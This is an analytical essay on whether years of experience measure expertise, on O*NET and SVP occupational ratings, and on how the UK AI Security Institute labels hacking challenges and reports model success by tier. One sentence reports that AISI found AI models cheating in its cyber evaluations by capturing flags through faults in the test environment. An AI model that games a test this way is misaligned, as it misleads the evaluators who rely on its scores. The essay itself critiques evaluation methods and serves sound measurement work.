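The simplest explanation is that people improve quickly at first and then level off. McDaniel, Schmidt and Hunter (1988) found that experience predicted performance best in groups with little of it, as we would expect if people learned far more in their first year than in their eleventh. Ericsson writes that merely doing routine work proficiently may bring no further improvement. Ericsson and Harwell describe a study of pianists in which older professionals had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours and young experts for 17,927. The older pianists who still practised 10 to 15 hours a week only matched the young ones on musical tasks, probably because most of their later practice went into maintaining existing skills.

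Hambrick and colleagues also point out that practice can improve everyone in a group even when the people with the most practice aren't the best. If Ivo starts with a score of 60 and Marta with 30, and each gains two points per year of experience, Marta will have 50 after ten years, which is less than the 62 Ivo has after one. So experience can correlate weakly with performance even though nobody becomes a surgeon without years of training.

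The correlation also depends on who is studied. It tends to be weaker when a study includes only people with similar experience, a problem that statisticians call range restriction. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 across a whole profession. In a sample where experience varies half as much, it falls to about 0.28, even though each extra year adds as much to performance as before. This may partly explain why deliberate practice accounted for only 1% of the variation in performance among elite athletes in a later meta-analysis by Macnamara, Hambrick and a colleague.

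People leaving a profession can distort the measured effect of experience in either direction. Suppose ten recruits take a skill test, with one at each score from 1 to 10, and never improve. If the three weakest quit, the remaining veterans will average 7 and a new group of similar recruits will average 5.5, so experience will appear to help. If the three best become managers instead, the remaining veterans will average 4, and experience will appear to hurt performance.

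The choice of performance measure can also hide a benefit of expertise. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues gave 20 professionals half an hour to complete a data-science task with an AI agent. Participants who left more of the work to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to produce an invalid analysis. Those with more expertise in data science tended to check the agent's assumptions and finish less. A measure of output alone would have made their expertise look like a handicap. The study was small, so its results are best treated as a hypothesis.

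Finally, years of experience don't measure how much work people have done or how varied it was. For example, of two penetration testers with five years' experience each, one may have run the same checks on a thousand shopping websites, while the other may have tested forty systems, including a hospital network, a banking app and a factory's control software. The first is likely to be faster at testing websites, and the second is more likely to cope with an unfamiliar system.

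### When experience teaches

Larrick and Feiler's two conditions, a predictable task and good feedback, closely match those of other researchers. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements were often right. Yet in a joint 2009 paper they agreed on much the same conditions for trusting an expert's intuition and, as Goldfarb and colleagues note, added that experts need prolonged practice. James Shanteau had argued in 1992 that it also helps if experts can break problems into parts and check answers against a standard.

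Consistent with the first condition, Macnamara et al. found that practice explained 24% of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency.

How well experience predicts performance can vary widely within one field, such as forecasting. A meteorologist who predicts rain learns the result the next day and can make thousands of such predictions in a career. Shanteau put weather forecasters among the successful experts. A political analyst who predicts how long a government will last may wait a decade for one result, and by then the circumstances that produced it may have disappeared. But forecasters can add feedback. Goldfarb and colleagues note that the "superforecasters" studied by Philip Tetlock, who combined their judgement with structured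 methods and regular calibration, did much better than experts who used neither. Someone who has made 300 scored predictions in two years may have learned more about forecasting than a diplomat has in thirty.

In law, the speed of feedback depends on the task. If a lawyer files a document in the wrong form, the court may reject it within days. A badly worded contract clause might cause no trouble for 15 years, and most contracts never reach a court, so the lawyer who drafted it may keep using the same wording. A judge who refuses bail never finds out whether the defendant would have come back for trial. Goldfarb and colleagues list legal reasoning among the areas where important tasks may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, but Shanteau placed court judges among the experts who perform poorly. Both could be right, because a long legal career can teach procedure much better than it teaches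 prediction.

Laboratory biologists get clear results, since the cells in a dish either grow or die. But the results are often slow, and a failure may have a dozen possible causes, including a bad batch of chemicals or a faulty incubator. The number of times a biologist has performed a procedure is probably a better guide to skill than years of experience. A technician who performs a procedure twice every working day will have done it about 500 times after a year, while a researcher who performs it once a week will take ten years to reach that number. The researcher may still be better at designing a new experiment, because repeating a procedure does little to teach that skill.

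Penetration testers get clear, immediate feedback when an attack works, because they gain access to the system. If an attempt fails, they can change one detail and try again within seconds. But a tester who finds nothing can't easily tell whether the system is secure or they missed a flaw, and may never find out. The attacks that work also change over time, as software companies fix whole classes of weakness and new products introduce others. A veteran may have spent their first five years on attacks that no longer work, so recent practice on similar systems is likely to predict success better than years of experience.

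## How occupational analysis rates the experience that work requires

A job can require a minimum of preparation even where experience is a poor guide to which of two professionals is better. Labour agencies have estimated these minimums for decades as part of occupational analysis, the systematic description of the tasks, skills, training and experience that jobs require. AI researchers now use the agencies' data to choose tasks and describe how demanding they are.

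### Nine levels of preparation

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (1991) rates each job by its Specific Vocational Preparation (SVP), the time a typical worker needs to learn to do the job at an average level. O\*NET, the database that replaced the dictionary, groups occupations into broader Job Zones.

| SVP level | Preparation time | Original Job Zone |
| --- | --- | --- |
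| 1 | Short demonstration only | 1 |
| 2 | Up to 1 month | 1 |
| 3 | Over 1 month, up to 3 months | 1 |
| 4 | Over 3 months, up to 6 months | 2 |
| 5 | Over 6 months, up to 1 year | 2 |
| 6 | Over 1 year, up to 2 years | 3 |
| 7 | Over 2 years, up to 4 years | 4 |
| 8 | Over 4 years, up to 10 years | 5 |
| 9 | Over 10 years | 5 |

O\*NET OnLine's *Job Zones* now lists only four zones, because the programme merged the lowest two in February 2026.

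The top level looks like AISI's "over 10 years of experience", but SVP counts schooling as well as work. It includes apprenticeships, employer training, time in less responsible jobs that lead to the one being rated, and the vocational part of a college education. O\*NET OnLine gives the example of surgeons, who need four years of college and five to seven more years of medical training. Depending on how much of the college education counts, a surgeon could reach level 9 on the first day of independent practice.

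SVP also sets a lower standard than AISI does, because it measures the time people need to become average at a job, whereas AISI's "expert" is a veteran with deep knowledge of the field. SVP leaves out the time a qualified worker needs to get used to the special conditions of a new job, so it excludes much of the task-specific context that makes an engineer with eight years at one company so useful there.

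The move to Job Zones made the time bands even less precise. According to *Procedures for O\*NET Job Zone Assignment* (Rivkin and Craven, 2021), the developers mapped over 12,000 dictionary entries onto 1,122 broader occupations and averaged the SVP levels within each. If one occupation combined a level 5 job, which takes at most a year to learn, with a level 9 job, which takes over ten years, the average would be 7. That would put the occupation in Zone 4 and imply two to four years of preparation, which is wrong for both jobs.

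### How O\*NET collects its ratings

O\*NET describes each occupation with a list of task statements, usually a sentence each. The programme surveys people who hold the job or experts on the occupation. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that data from these surveys now cover 912 occupations. Respondents say whether each task is relevant to their job, how important it is, and how often they do it, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". They don't rate how hard each task is or how much experience it takes.

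In O\*NET's questionnaires, respondents also rate the level of knowledge or activity that their work demands, on a seven-point scale with examples near the bottom, middle and top. The questions refer to what is needed "to perform your current job", so each rating covers the whole job. Trained analysts rate skills and abilities, again for whole occupations.

A separate questionnaire covers required education, related work experience and on-the-job training. The experience question has 11 possible answers, from none to over ten years. Two analysts with graduate degrees in industrial-organizational psychology use the results to assign a Job Zone, and a senior analyst settles disagreements.

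Rivkin and Craven say that education is the main criterion for assigning zones. Analysts normally start an occupation in Zone 4 if it requires a bachelor's degree and in Zone 5 if it requires more. A long period of related experience can raise the zone, but this mostly affects occupations that need little education. When analysts review the experience data, they pool all answers above six years, so they treat seven years and fifteen years alike. A newly qualified pharmacist therefore works in a higher-zone occupation (Zone 5) than a master electrician with 25 years' experience (Zone 3).

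The survey answers also depend on how employers hire. For new occupations without survey data, analysts consult other sources, including the experience requirements in job advertisements. An employer with hundreds of applicants may ask for five years of experience to shorten the list. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that experience gained before hiring barely predicts performance, which is a reason to doubt that such requirements closely match what the work needs.

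### Agreement, age and drift

*A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies. Ratings by job holders were less reliable than those by analysts or technical experts. Scales for frequency and importance were the most reliable. Scales for difficulty, which measure what an evaluator most wants to know, were less reliable.

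Averages can be reliable even when individuals disagree a great deal. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When the reliability of a single rater is 0.3, which is poor, the average of 20 raters has a reliability of about 0.90. Another 20 raters would therefore produce a similar average, but people in the same occupation may still do different work. One accountant may spend the year on tax returns and another on fraud investigations, and the average of their answers may describe neither job.

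Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, scored all 19,265 O\*NET task statements and found the same pattern. The scores separate execution (producing a first version of something) from evaluation (judging whether it is correct). In a check of 200 tasks, the execution score correlated at 0.81 with the average of four human coders, although the coders disagreed substantially with each other.

Much of the data is also several years old. O\*NET's August 2026 release updated education, training and Job Zone data for 168 occupations. At 168 a year, updating all 912 would take more than five years. In 2021, Rivkin and Craven put the number at about 100 a year, which implies a nine-year cycle. O\*NET left the examples on its level scales unchanged from the mid-1990s until about 2021, when it revised many of them. In the same year, it enlarged its samples of workplaces to make up for falling response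 rates.

An occupation's Job Zone can change even if its tasks don't. Education carries the most weight, so a zone can rise when employers start to ask for degrees. O\*NET has also merged the bottom zones, because automation and rising skill requirements had left few occupations in Zone 1 (Rivkin and Gregory, 2025, *O\*NET Job Zones in Transition*). In 2026 it moved computer systems analysts from Zone 3 to Zone 4 after evaluating the data behind the assignment (O\*NET, *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*).

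### One zone for every task in a job

Each occupation has a single Job Zone, which covers all of its tasks. Graphic designers, for example, are in Zone 4. Most occupations in this zone require a bachelor's degree, and the SVP range corresponds to two to four years of preparation. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reproduces four of the O\*NET task statements for graphic designers. The right-hand column below is a rough judgement of how a design studio might divide the work.

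| O\*NET task (shortened) | Would a first-year designer do it? |
| --- | --- |
| Key information into a computer to create layouts | Yes, probably in the first week |
| Create designs, concepts and sample layouts | Yes, for small projects |
| Prepare sketches, discuss them with clients or supervisors, and make changes | Yes, though a senior colleague may lead the client meeting |
| Review final layouts and suggest improvements | Only for their own work or a colleague's simple work |

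An AI system that keyed text into a layout would have done a task from a Zone 4 occupation, but the task does not need two to four years of preparation. A school leaver could learn it in an afternoon. Reviewing layouts is closer to what people mean by expertise. In Gan's terms it is evaluation, and a studio would usually give it to someone who has already produced many layouts.

Even a single task statement covers work of very different difficulty. "Create designs" could mean a poster for a school play or a new brand identity for an airline. A first-year designer might do the poster well, but few companies would trust them with the airline's identity. To label a test task by the experience it needs, an evaluator has to look at the specific assignment.

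Job Zones can also understate how hard a task is. Electricians are in Zone 3, but when a fault stops a factory's machines once a fortnight, perhaps only the most experienced electrician on the site can trace it. An evaluator who relied on Job Zones would rate tracing this fault as easier than keying in text for a layout.

### Frameworks for cybersecurity work

Some frameworks describe work in more detail than O\*NET. The NICE Framework, which the US standards agency NIST publishes, lists the work roles, tasks, knowledge and skills involved in cybersecurity, whatever a worker's job title. An evaluator could use it to identify which skills a hacking challenge tests. But it does not specify how many years people need to learn the knowledge and skills it lists.

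It is also hard to say who belongs to the profession. NCSES's *Cybersecurity Workforce Definitions Report* (2024), which contractors wrote for a US government statistics agency, found no comprehensive definition of the American cybersecurity workforce. European and British frameworks cover a narrower set of job titles. The report proposes counting people as core workers if security is their primary or secondary work activity. That would include both a full-time penetration tester and a network administrator whose second duty is security. A baseline drawn from "cybersecurity professionals" could consist mostly of either group, and the two would probably score very differently on a test of breaking into computer systems.

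### Finding out what one task demands

Researchers can study what a single task requires through cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for uncovering the knowledge and decisions behind skilled work. In a typical interview, the analyst takes an expert through the task step by step and asks, at each decision, what the expert noticed, what else they considered and what a beginner would get wrong. In a think-aloud protocol, experts describe their thinking while they do the task, and the analyst looks for the points where they make judgements.

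Another approach is to ask about critical incidents, which are events where someone's actions made a clear difference. These are useful because routine cases often don't require expertise. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993), in *Critical Decision Method*, interviewed experienced nurses about premature babies whose infections they had recognised. More than a third of the warning signs the nurses used were missing from the medical literature.

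Simply asking experts to describe what they do works much less well. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged section of artery. Surgeons who described the procedure without a structured interview left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. A cognitive task analysis with one surgeon produced a much more complete description. It's risky to generalise from one interview, but Chao and Salvendy (1994) had also found that a single expert programmer's explanation covered only about 30% to 50% of the steps they took, depending on the task. Combining the explanations of six programmers covered most of the steps.

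When experts leave decisions out of a description of their work, the usual explanation is that practice has made those decisions automatic, so they don't think to mention them. For the same reason, an expert who reads a test task and estimates how much experience it needs may overlook the steps that would stop a beginner.

Cognitive task analysis takes a lot of time, however. If an analyst interviewed three experts for two hours each about every task, a test with 100 tasks would take 600 hours of experts' time, plus the time to transcribe and analyse the interviews. At the same rate, O\*NET's 19,265 task statements would take over 115,000 hours of experts' time. The method also doesn't measure how many years of experience a task requires. It can show that a task depends on recognising a rare pattern, but not how long people take to learn to recognise it.

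### The Stanford audit of worker tasks

AI researchers have mostly used O\*NET as a source of tasks. Shao and colleagues at Stanford University studied which tasks workers would like AI agents to do and which ones agents could do. They used a language model to select O\*NET tasks that people can do on a computer, and ended up with 844 tasks from 104 occupations. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers rated tasks from their own occupations on how much they wanted AI to take over each task and how much they would need to collaborate with it. For each task, at least two experts from a group of 52 AI experts then judged what existing agents could do.

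The experts agreed only moderately, even though the researchers added reviews to keep the ratings of each task fairly close together. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It was 0.54 for how far agents could automate a task and 0.51 for how much human involvement the task would need. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

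How much workers wanted automation varied even more. After the researchers adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI, differences between tasks accounted for only 5% of the remaining variation. The rest came from differences between people rating the same task and from noise. The share rose to about 40% in a subset of 238 tasks, but the researchers had chosen these partly because workers agreed about them, which almost guaranteed a higher figure.

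Wanting help with a task is different from judging what it requires, so these results don't show that workers disagree about what their tasks require. The survey also asked how much specific expertise each task needs. According to the AI experts, the tasks where human involvement was essential stood out for needing expertise and communication with other people. The audit is therefore a useful record of where people believed expertise mattered, but no AI system attempted the tasks, and nobody checked whether beginners could do them. The experts were also judging the agents of early 2025, so their judgements are now badly out of date.

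### "Rising Tides"

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had AI models do examples of O\*NET tasks and asked workers to judge the results. They first used GPT-4 to find the tasks where a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 tasks, or about 63% of the total. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information.

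The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models. Each worker first confirmed that an example was realistic and representative of the task, then rated five models' answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. The researchers didn't tell the workers that AI had written the answers. By July 2026, the researchers had 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

| Quality of the answer, in the worker's judgement | Share of answers |
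| --- | --- |
| Usable without edits (7 or higher) | 60.0% |
| At least as good as an average worker's (8 or higher) | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker's (9) | 27.0% |

These figures are averages that include small and old models. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models gave usable answers roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will give usable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time. They regard this as an upper bound because it assumes progress continues at the same pace. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025, so the measured rates probably understate what current systems can do.

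The study is strong evidence that AI can produce acceptable written work across a very wide range of occupations, but it is weaker evidence about expertise. Workers needed only six months' experience in the occupation to take part, and the highest rating meant only that an answer was better than an average worker's. The workers also had no human answers to compare with the AI's, unlike the graders in GDPval, a test that covers 44 occupations.

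No one measured how much experience the examples required, either. The researchers told GPT-5 to aim the difficulty at an experienced worker with the occupation's usual education and training. The workers confirmed that the examples were realistic, but that doesn't show they were difficult, since easy tasks can also be realistic.

It's also hard to know how reliable the ratings are. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as implausible estimates of how long tasks take. They could directly verify only some participants' work experience, though those participants gave similar ratings to the others. Since only one worker rated the answers to each example, the researchers couldn't measure how often two workers would have agreed. Random disagreement has little effect on an average of 60,000 ratings, but if workers generally tended to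 be too generous, every figure in the table would be too high.

Generous grading is most likely where mistakes are hard to see. In one example, a restaurant's till has broken and a waiter must write three separate bills for a table. One model charged two of the bills $6 each for a plate of calamari that cost $6 in total. A waiter with six months' experience could easily catch this. In another example, the task is to design a nine-month programme to develop future leaders at a manufacturing company with 1,200 employees, which takes a person about a week. Even a specialist who has run several such programmes would struggle to tell from a 700-word answer whether this one would work, and someone with six months in the job may notice only that the answer covers everything requested.

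## Labelling test tasks by years of experience

Occupational databases don't rate how much experience individual tasks need, so evaluators who want such ratings have to produce their own. AISI has done this for its narrow cyber suite, the shorter hacking tasks behind its claim about ten years of experience. The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden "flag", usually a random string of characters. A program can then check the answer.

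### The four tiers

AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers. The table combines the tier definitions from AISI's trends report with the task counts from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). For that paper, AISI used 70 of the suite's 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with older ones.

| Tier | Cybersecurity experience | AISI's examples | Tasks |
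| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical non-expert | Little or none | Data analysts, engineers | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years, or a specialism in one area | Ransomware developers, security operations analysts | 19 |
| Expert | At least 10 years | Veterans with deep knowledge of both attack and defence | 8 |

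The practitioner tier is so wide that a model could advance from tasks that suit someone with three years' experience to tasks that suit someone with nine without leaving it. The tier also includes specialists regardless of experience, so a ransomware developer who started two years ago could count as a practitioner.

Ten years is a strict threshold by the standards of other cybersecurity research. The 20 "security experts" interviewed for *Design of Secure Coding Challenges for Cybersecurity Education in the Industry* (2021) had an average of four years in the industry, which would make a typical one a practitioner on AISI's scale. In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2021), five years' experience and a self-rating of four out of five were enough to count as an expert. Professionals disagree about whether to judge expertise by years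 of experience. In *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes* (2024), ten US government staff who search networks for intruders brought up experience when they discussed expertise. Five thought it a good sign of expertise and four had doubts.

AISI's trends report defines the apprentice tier inconsistently. Its list of milestones puts apprentice-level tasks at "<1 year of experience", while its glossary gives one to three years. AISI also used one to three years in 2024 and in July 2026, so the milestone is probably a mistake rather than an older definition. Readers who compare the milestone with the July 2026 figure may think that AISI made the tier harder and that later scores understate progress. The lower figure also exaggerates how much models improved between 2023 and 2025, because an increase from under one year to over ten is more than tenfold, while an increase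 from three years to ten is just over threefold.

Even with the correct bands, calculating a rate of progress this way would be wrong, because years of experience aren't units of difficulty. The step from apprentice to practitioner may be much larger or smaller than the step from practitioner to expert.

### Who assigns the labels

The American and British institutes' joint report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes how the British institute labelled the 47 tasks then in its suite. Whoever created a task, or adapted it from a public source, proposed a rating. An in-house cybersecurity researcher then adjusted the ratings to make them consistent. For 15 tasks from a public hacking competition, the reviewers also knew something about how contestants had done, but they had no such results for the other 32.

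Reviewers rated each task separately in up to nine areas of cybersecurity. For example, they rated breaking out of a "chroot jail", which confines a program to one part of a computer's file system, as apprentice-level in exploiting weaknesses but only non-expert level in network operations. The scale also had two levels above "expert", for moderately and well-resourced nation states, but no task reached them.

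Having one researcher check every rating makes the labels consistent but not necessarily accurate. If that person overestimates how long people take to learn reverse engineering, every reverse-engineering task may end up a tier too high. The report also acknowledges that the grading was not blinded, and that the tasks may not reflect realistic work for the people named in the tiers.

*Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) describes a more careful way to collect expert judgements. In this project to write tests for students, experts had to answer each question before they saw the intended answer and rated the question. Someone who has just failed a task is less likely to call it easy. AISI's suite has doubled in size since 2024, and the institute may have changed its method too.

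### Results by tier

AISI has published success rates by tier since 2024, but it has not always counted success in the same way.

| Models | Tier | Success rate | What AISI counted | Limit per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of late 2023 | Apprentice | Under 9% | Average over attempts | Not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Technical non-expert (29 tasks) | 90% ± 6 | At least one success in 10 | Number of messages |
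| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Apprentice (14 tasks) | 36% ± 13 | At least one success in 10 | Number of messages |
| Best of 2025 | Apprentice | 50% | Average over attempts | Not given |
| Best of 2025 | Expert | Above zero | Average over attempts | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Expert | 73% | Average over 5 attempts | 50 million tokens |

The margins for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are one standard error, calculated here from the number of tasks. AISI's charts also show error bars of one standard error, which are about half as wide as a 95% confidence interval.

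The 2024 figures look much better than average success rates across attempts would. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. The gap was smaller in a test of OpenAI's o1 on *Cybench* (2024), a public set of 40 hacking challenges. According to US AISI (2024), o1 succeeded in 34.5% of attempts and solved 45% of the challenges at least once. In the same report, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 46% on 13 apprentice tasks, a month after the score of 36% on 14. Those scores represent six and five solved tasks, so solving one more task and removing another from the tier added ten points.

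The newer results are hard to compare across tiers because the token budgets differ. In April 2026 AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt in the lower two tiers and 50 million in the upper two, a difference of more than four doublings. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects in other fields and recommends reporting how success changes with the budget instead of a single score.

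In July 2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In every tier, it did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. By then the suite was becoming too easy for the strongest systems. A newer version of Mythos Preview had solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with the lower token limit. AISI's latest cyber results, from December 2026, come from an attack on a simulated network rather than from these tiered tasks.

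### How much eight tasks can show

Suppose a model solves six of the eight expert tasks, or 75%. If we treat the eight as a sample of all the expert-level tasks that AISI might have written, the model's success rate on the full set could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.75), n is the number of tasks (8), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.67 ± 0.26, or about 41% to 93%, so a model with this score might fail most expert-level tasks or solve nearly all of them.

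Running the model again does not add tasks. If it solves the same six of eight tasks every time, ten runs will produce 60 successes in 80 attempts. An analyst who treated these as 80 separate tasks would get an interval of 65% to 83%, which is far too narrow, because the extra runs don't show how the model would do on other tasks. To get a margin of about ten points either side, AISI would need around 70 expert tasks, as many as the July test had in all four tiers.

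Labelling errors also matter more in a small tier. Each of the eight tasks is worth 12.5 percentage points, so one practitioner task wrongly placed in this tier could noticeably change the score. The interval does not account for such errors. It also assumes the tasks are a random sample, but AISI can only include work that ends in finding a flag.

### Four meanings of "requires ten years"

AISI sometimes omits the word "typically" from the claim, as in its March 2026 post. The technology news site DIGIT repeated the British government's phrase "up to 10 years". The claim that a task requires ten years of experience could mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence.

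Taken literally, a label of ten years' experience means that nobody with less can do the task. No study could prove this, because the next person to try, perhaps a talented 19-year-old, might succeed and disprove it.

A weaker claim is that most people with less experience would fail. An evaluator could test this by giving the task to 20 penetration testers with five to nine years' experience. If four of them solved it, the 95% confidence interval for the group's success rate would be about 8% to 42%, entirely below half. Testers with more than ten years' experience would also need to do clearly better, because otherwise the task may be hard for everyone. If each task took a day, testing the less experienced group on all eight expert tasks would take 160 person-days.

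Some evidence of this kind exists for other hacking challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, draws on research in which beginners and technically skilled people, some with a background in cybersecurity, had up to eight hours and the help of AI chatbots from August 2025. They still found the harder challenges very difficult, which suggests that the challenges needed real expertise, but doesn't show whether they needed three years of it or ten. According to RAND, people without cyber expertise can now solve all of these challenges with AI agents. An experience label therefore has to specify what help people may use.

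"Requires ten years" could also mean that the people who do the task usually have that much experience. A survey of people who have done it would be enough to check this. The answer can differ from that of the previous test. Suppose that 100 of a country's 1,000 penetration testers have ten years' experience, and that half of them can do a task, compared with 10% of the others. Most testers with less experience would fail, yet they would make up 90 of the 140 people who can do the task, or 64%. The reverse can happen if a bank lets only senior staff test its payment system, even though many junior staff could do the work.

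The least demanding meaning of a ten-year label is that someone who knows the field judged that the task needs ten years of experience. To support this, an evaluator only has to record who made the judgement and how, ideally with several independent raters and a measure of how well they agreed. AISI's published method supports this meaning, but neither the method nor AISI's timings of experts establish the others. In most professions, years of experience are also only weakly linked to performance, which is another reason not to read the labels literally.

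### From solved tasks to a ten-year professional

A reader who hears that a model completes tasks requiring ten years of experience may conclude that it has the skill of a professional with ten years' experience. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The model solved the tasks fairly and reliably.
2. People generally need about ten years' experience to solve them.
3. The model solved them using abilities like those people gain over ten years.
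4. The tasks represent the work of a ten-year professional.

The evidence for fair and reliable success is reasonably good. Mythos Preview usually succeeded at expert tasks. Flags are random strings that are hard to guess, so a model gains little if testers tell it whether its answer is correct, as they did in the data that McFadyen and colleagues used. However, AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds a flag through a fault in the test environment, it gets credit for a task it did not do. Evaluators therefore need to check how the model reached its answers.

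The claim that people need ten years of experience is much weaker, since it rests mainly on the judgement of task writers and reviewers.

A model may also succeed without the abilities that people develop over a career. It could have seen the solution during training, which is why AISI writes private tasks. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones, though there were too few tasks to tell whether memorisation was the reason. A model can be far more persistent than a person, too. AISI's attempts with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and at that price an agent can explore many dead ends that an experienced tester would recognise and avoid.

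It makes little difference to the owner of a hacked system whether the attacker used good judgement or repeated attempts, but it matters more for predicting how a model would do elsewhere. An agent that succeeds on its 200th attempt in a test may be caught on its third in a network with alarms.

The last premise, that the tasks represent a professional's work, is the hardest to defend. AISI's definition of an expert includes deep knowledge of defence, but the tasks mostly test attack skills. *AgentLSD* (2026) points out that capture-the-flag challenges are constructed puzzles with artificial goals and don't come from systems in real use. They also test skills separately. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, says that solving isolated tasks and keeping a whole intrusion going are different capabilities. AISI's results support this distinction, since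 the version of Mythos Preview that did so well on expert tasks completed a simulated attack on a company network in only three of ten attempts.

A model that succeeds on expert tasks may still lack lower-level skills. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Professionals rarely lose that many earlier skills as they become experts.

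The 2026 results therefore support the narrower claim that Mythos Preview could usually solve a set of difficult, self-contained hacking puzzles that specialists had placed in AISI's top tier.

### Why evaluators use these labels anyway

Labelling tasks by years of experience takes much less time than having people attempt them. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each of the suite's 96 tasks, labelling takes 48 hours. If five people each spent a day on every task, testing would take 480 person-days, and five people would still be too few to determine how many years of experience a task requires.

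The labels are also easy to understand. A minister who has never seen a hacking challenge knows roughly what ten years in a profession means. The tiers correspond to kinds of attackers that governments already worry about, such as the less-skilled hackers for hire in the apprentice tier. More rigorous scales can be harder to interpret. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a scale inspired by item response theory, on which an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. The scores don't depend on anyone's opinion about years of experience, but they mean little to a reader who doesn't know the tasks.

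The order of the tiers also seems broadly right. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on non-expert tasks than on apprentice tasks, and models could solve some apprentice tasks more than a year before any model solved an expert one. This is good evidence that the reviewers can tell easier tasks from harder ones, but it doesn't support the specific numbers of years, since AISI could rename the tiers A, B, C and D without changing any results. Those letters would be enough for anyone who only wants to track progress, and would avoid the unsupported claim about people.

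### Other ways to divide hacking tasks

Many evaluators take challenges from existing competitions and label them by the intended contestants. Earlier collections used high-school and university competitions, while *Cybench* used recent professional-level ones. Anyone can check the label by looking up the competition. But the label describes who the organisers expected to take part, and most competitions mix easy and hard challenges. In *Cybench*, the fastest teams took two minutes to solve the easiest challenge and almost 25 hours to solve the hardest. A model that solves some "professional-level" challenges may therefore have solved only the easiest ones.

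Irregular's SOLVE+ scores the difficulty of a whole attack, from first access to data theft. This fits real operations better than rating each step separately, because an attack made up of easy steps can still be hard to complete.

RAND classifies attackers by their resources. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* summarises the lowest level as amateurs with up to $1,000 and several days, and the next as professionals with up to $10,000 and several weeks. Such limits are easier to apply to an AI agent than years of experience are, because an evaluator can give the agent $1,000 and several days and see what it can break into.

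## Labelling test tasks by the time a professional needs

Evaluators can measure how long a professional takes to finish a task more easily than they can check how many years of experience it requires. METR, a research non-profit, built its best-known measure of AI progress on such times. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an even chance of completing. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, because AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

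### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, and asked them to finish each task as quickly as possible. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The researchers excluded failed attempts and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). If every attempt had failed or nobody had tried the task, a researcher estimated the time instead.

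The tasks range from a few seconds to 30 hours:

| Task | Time for a person |
| --- | --- |
| Say which of four file names belongs to a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
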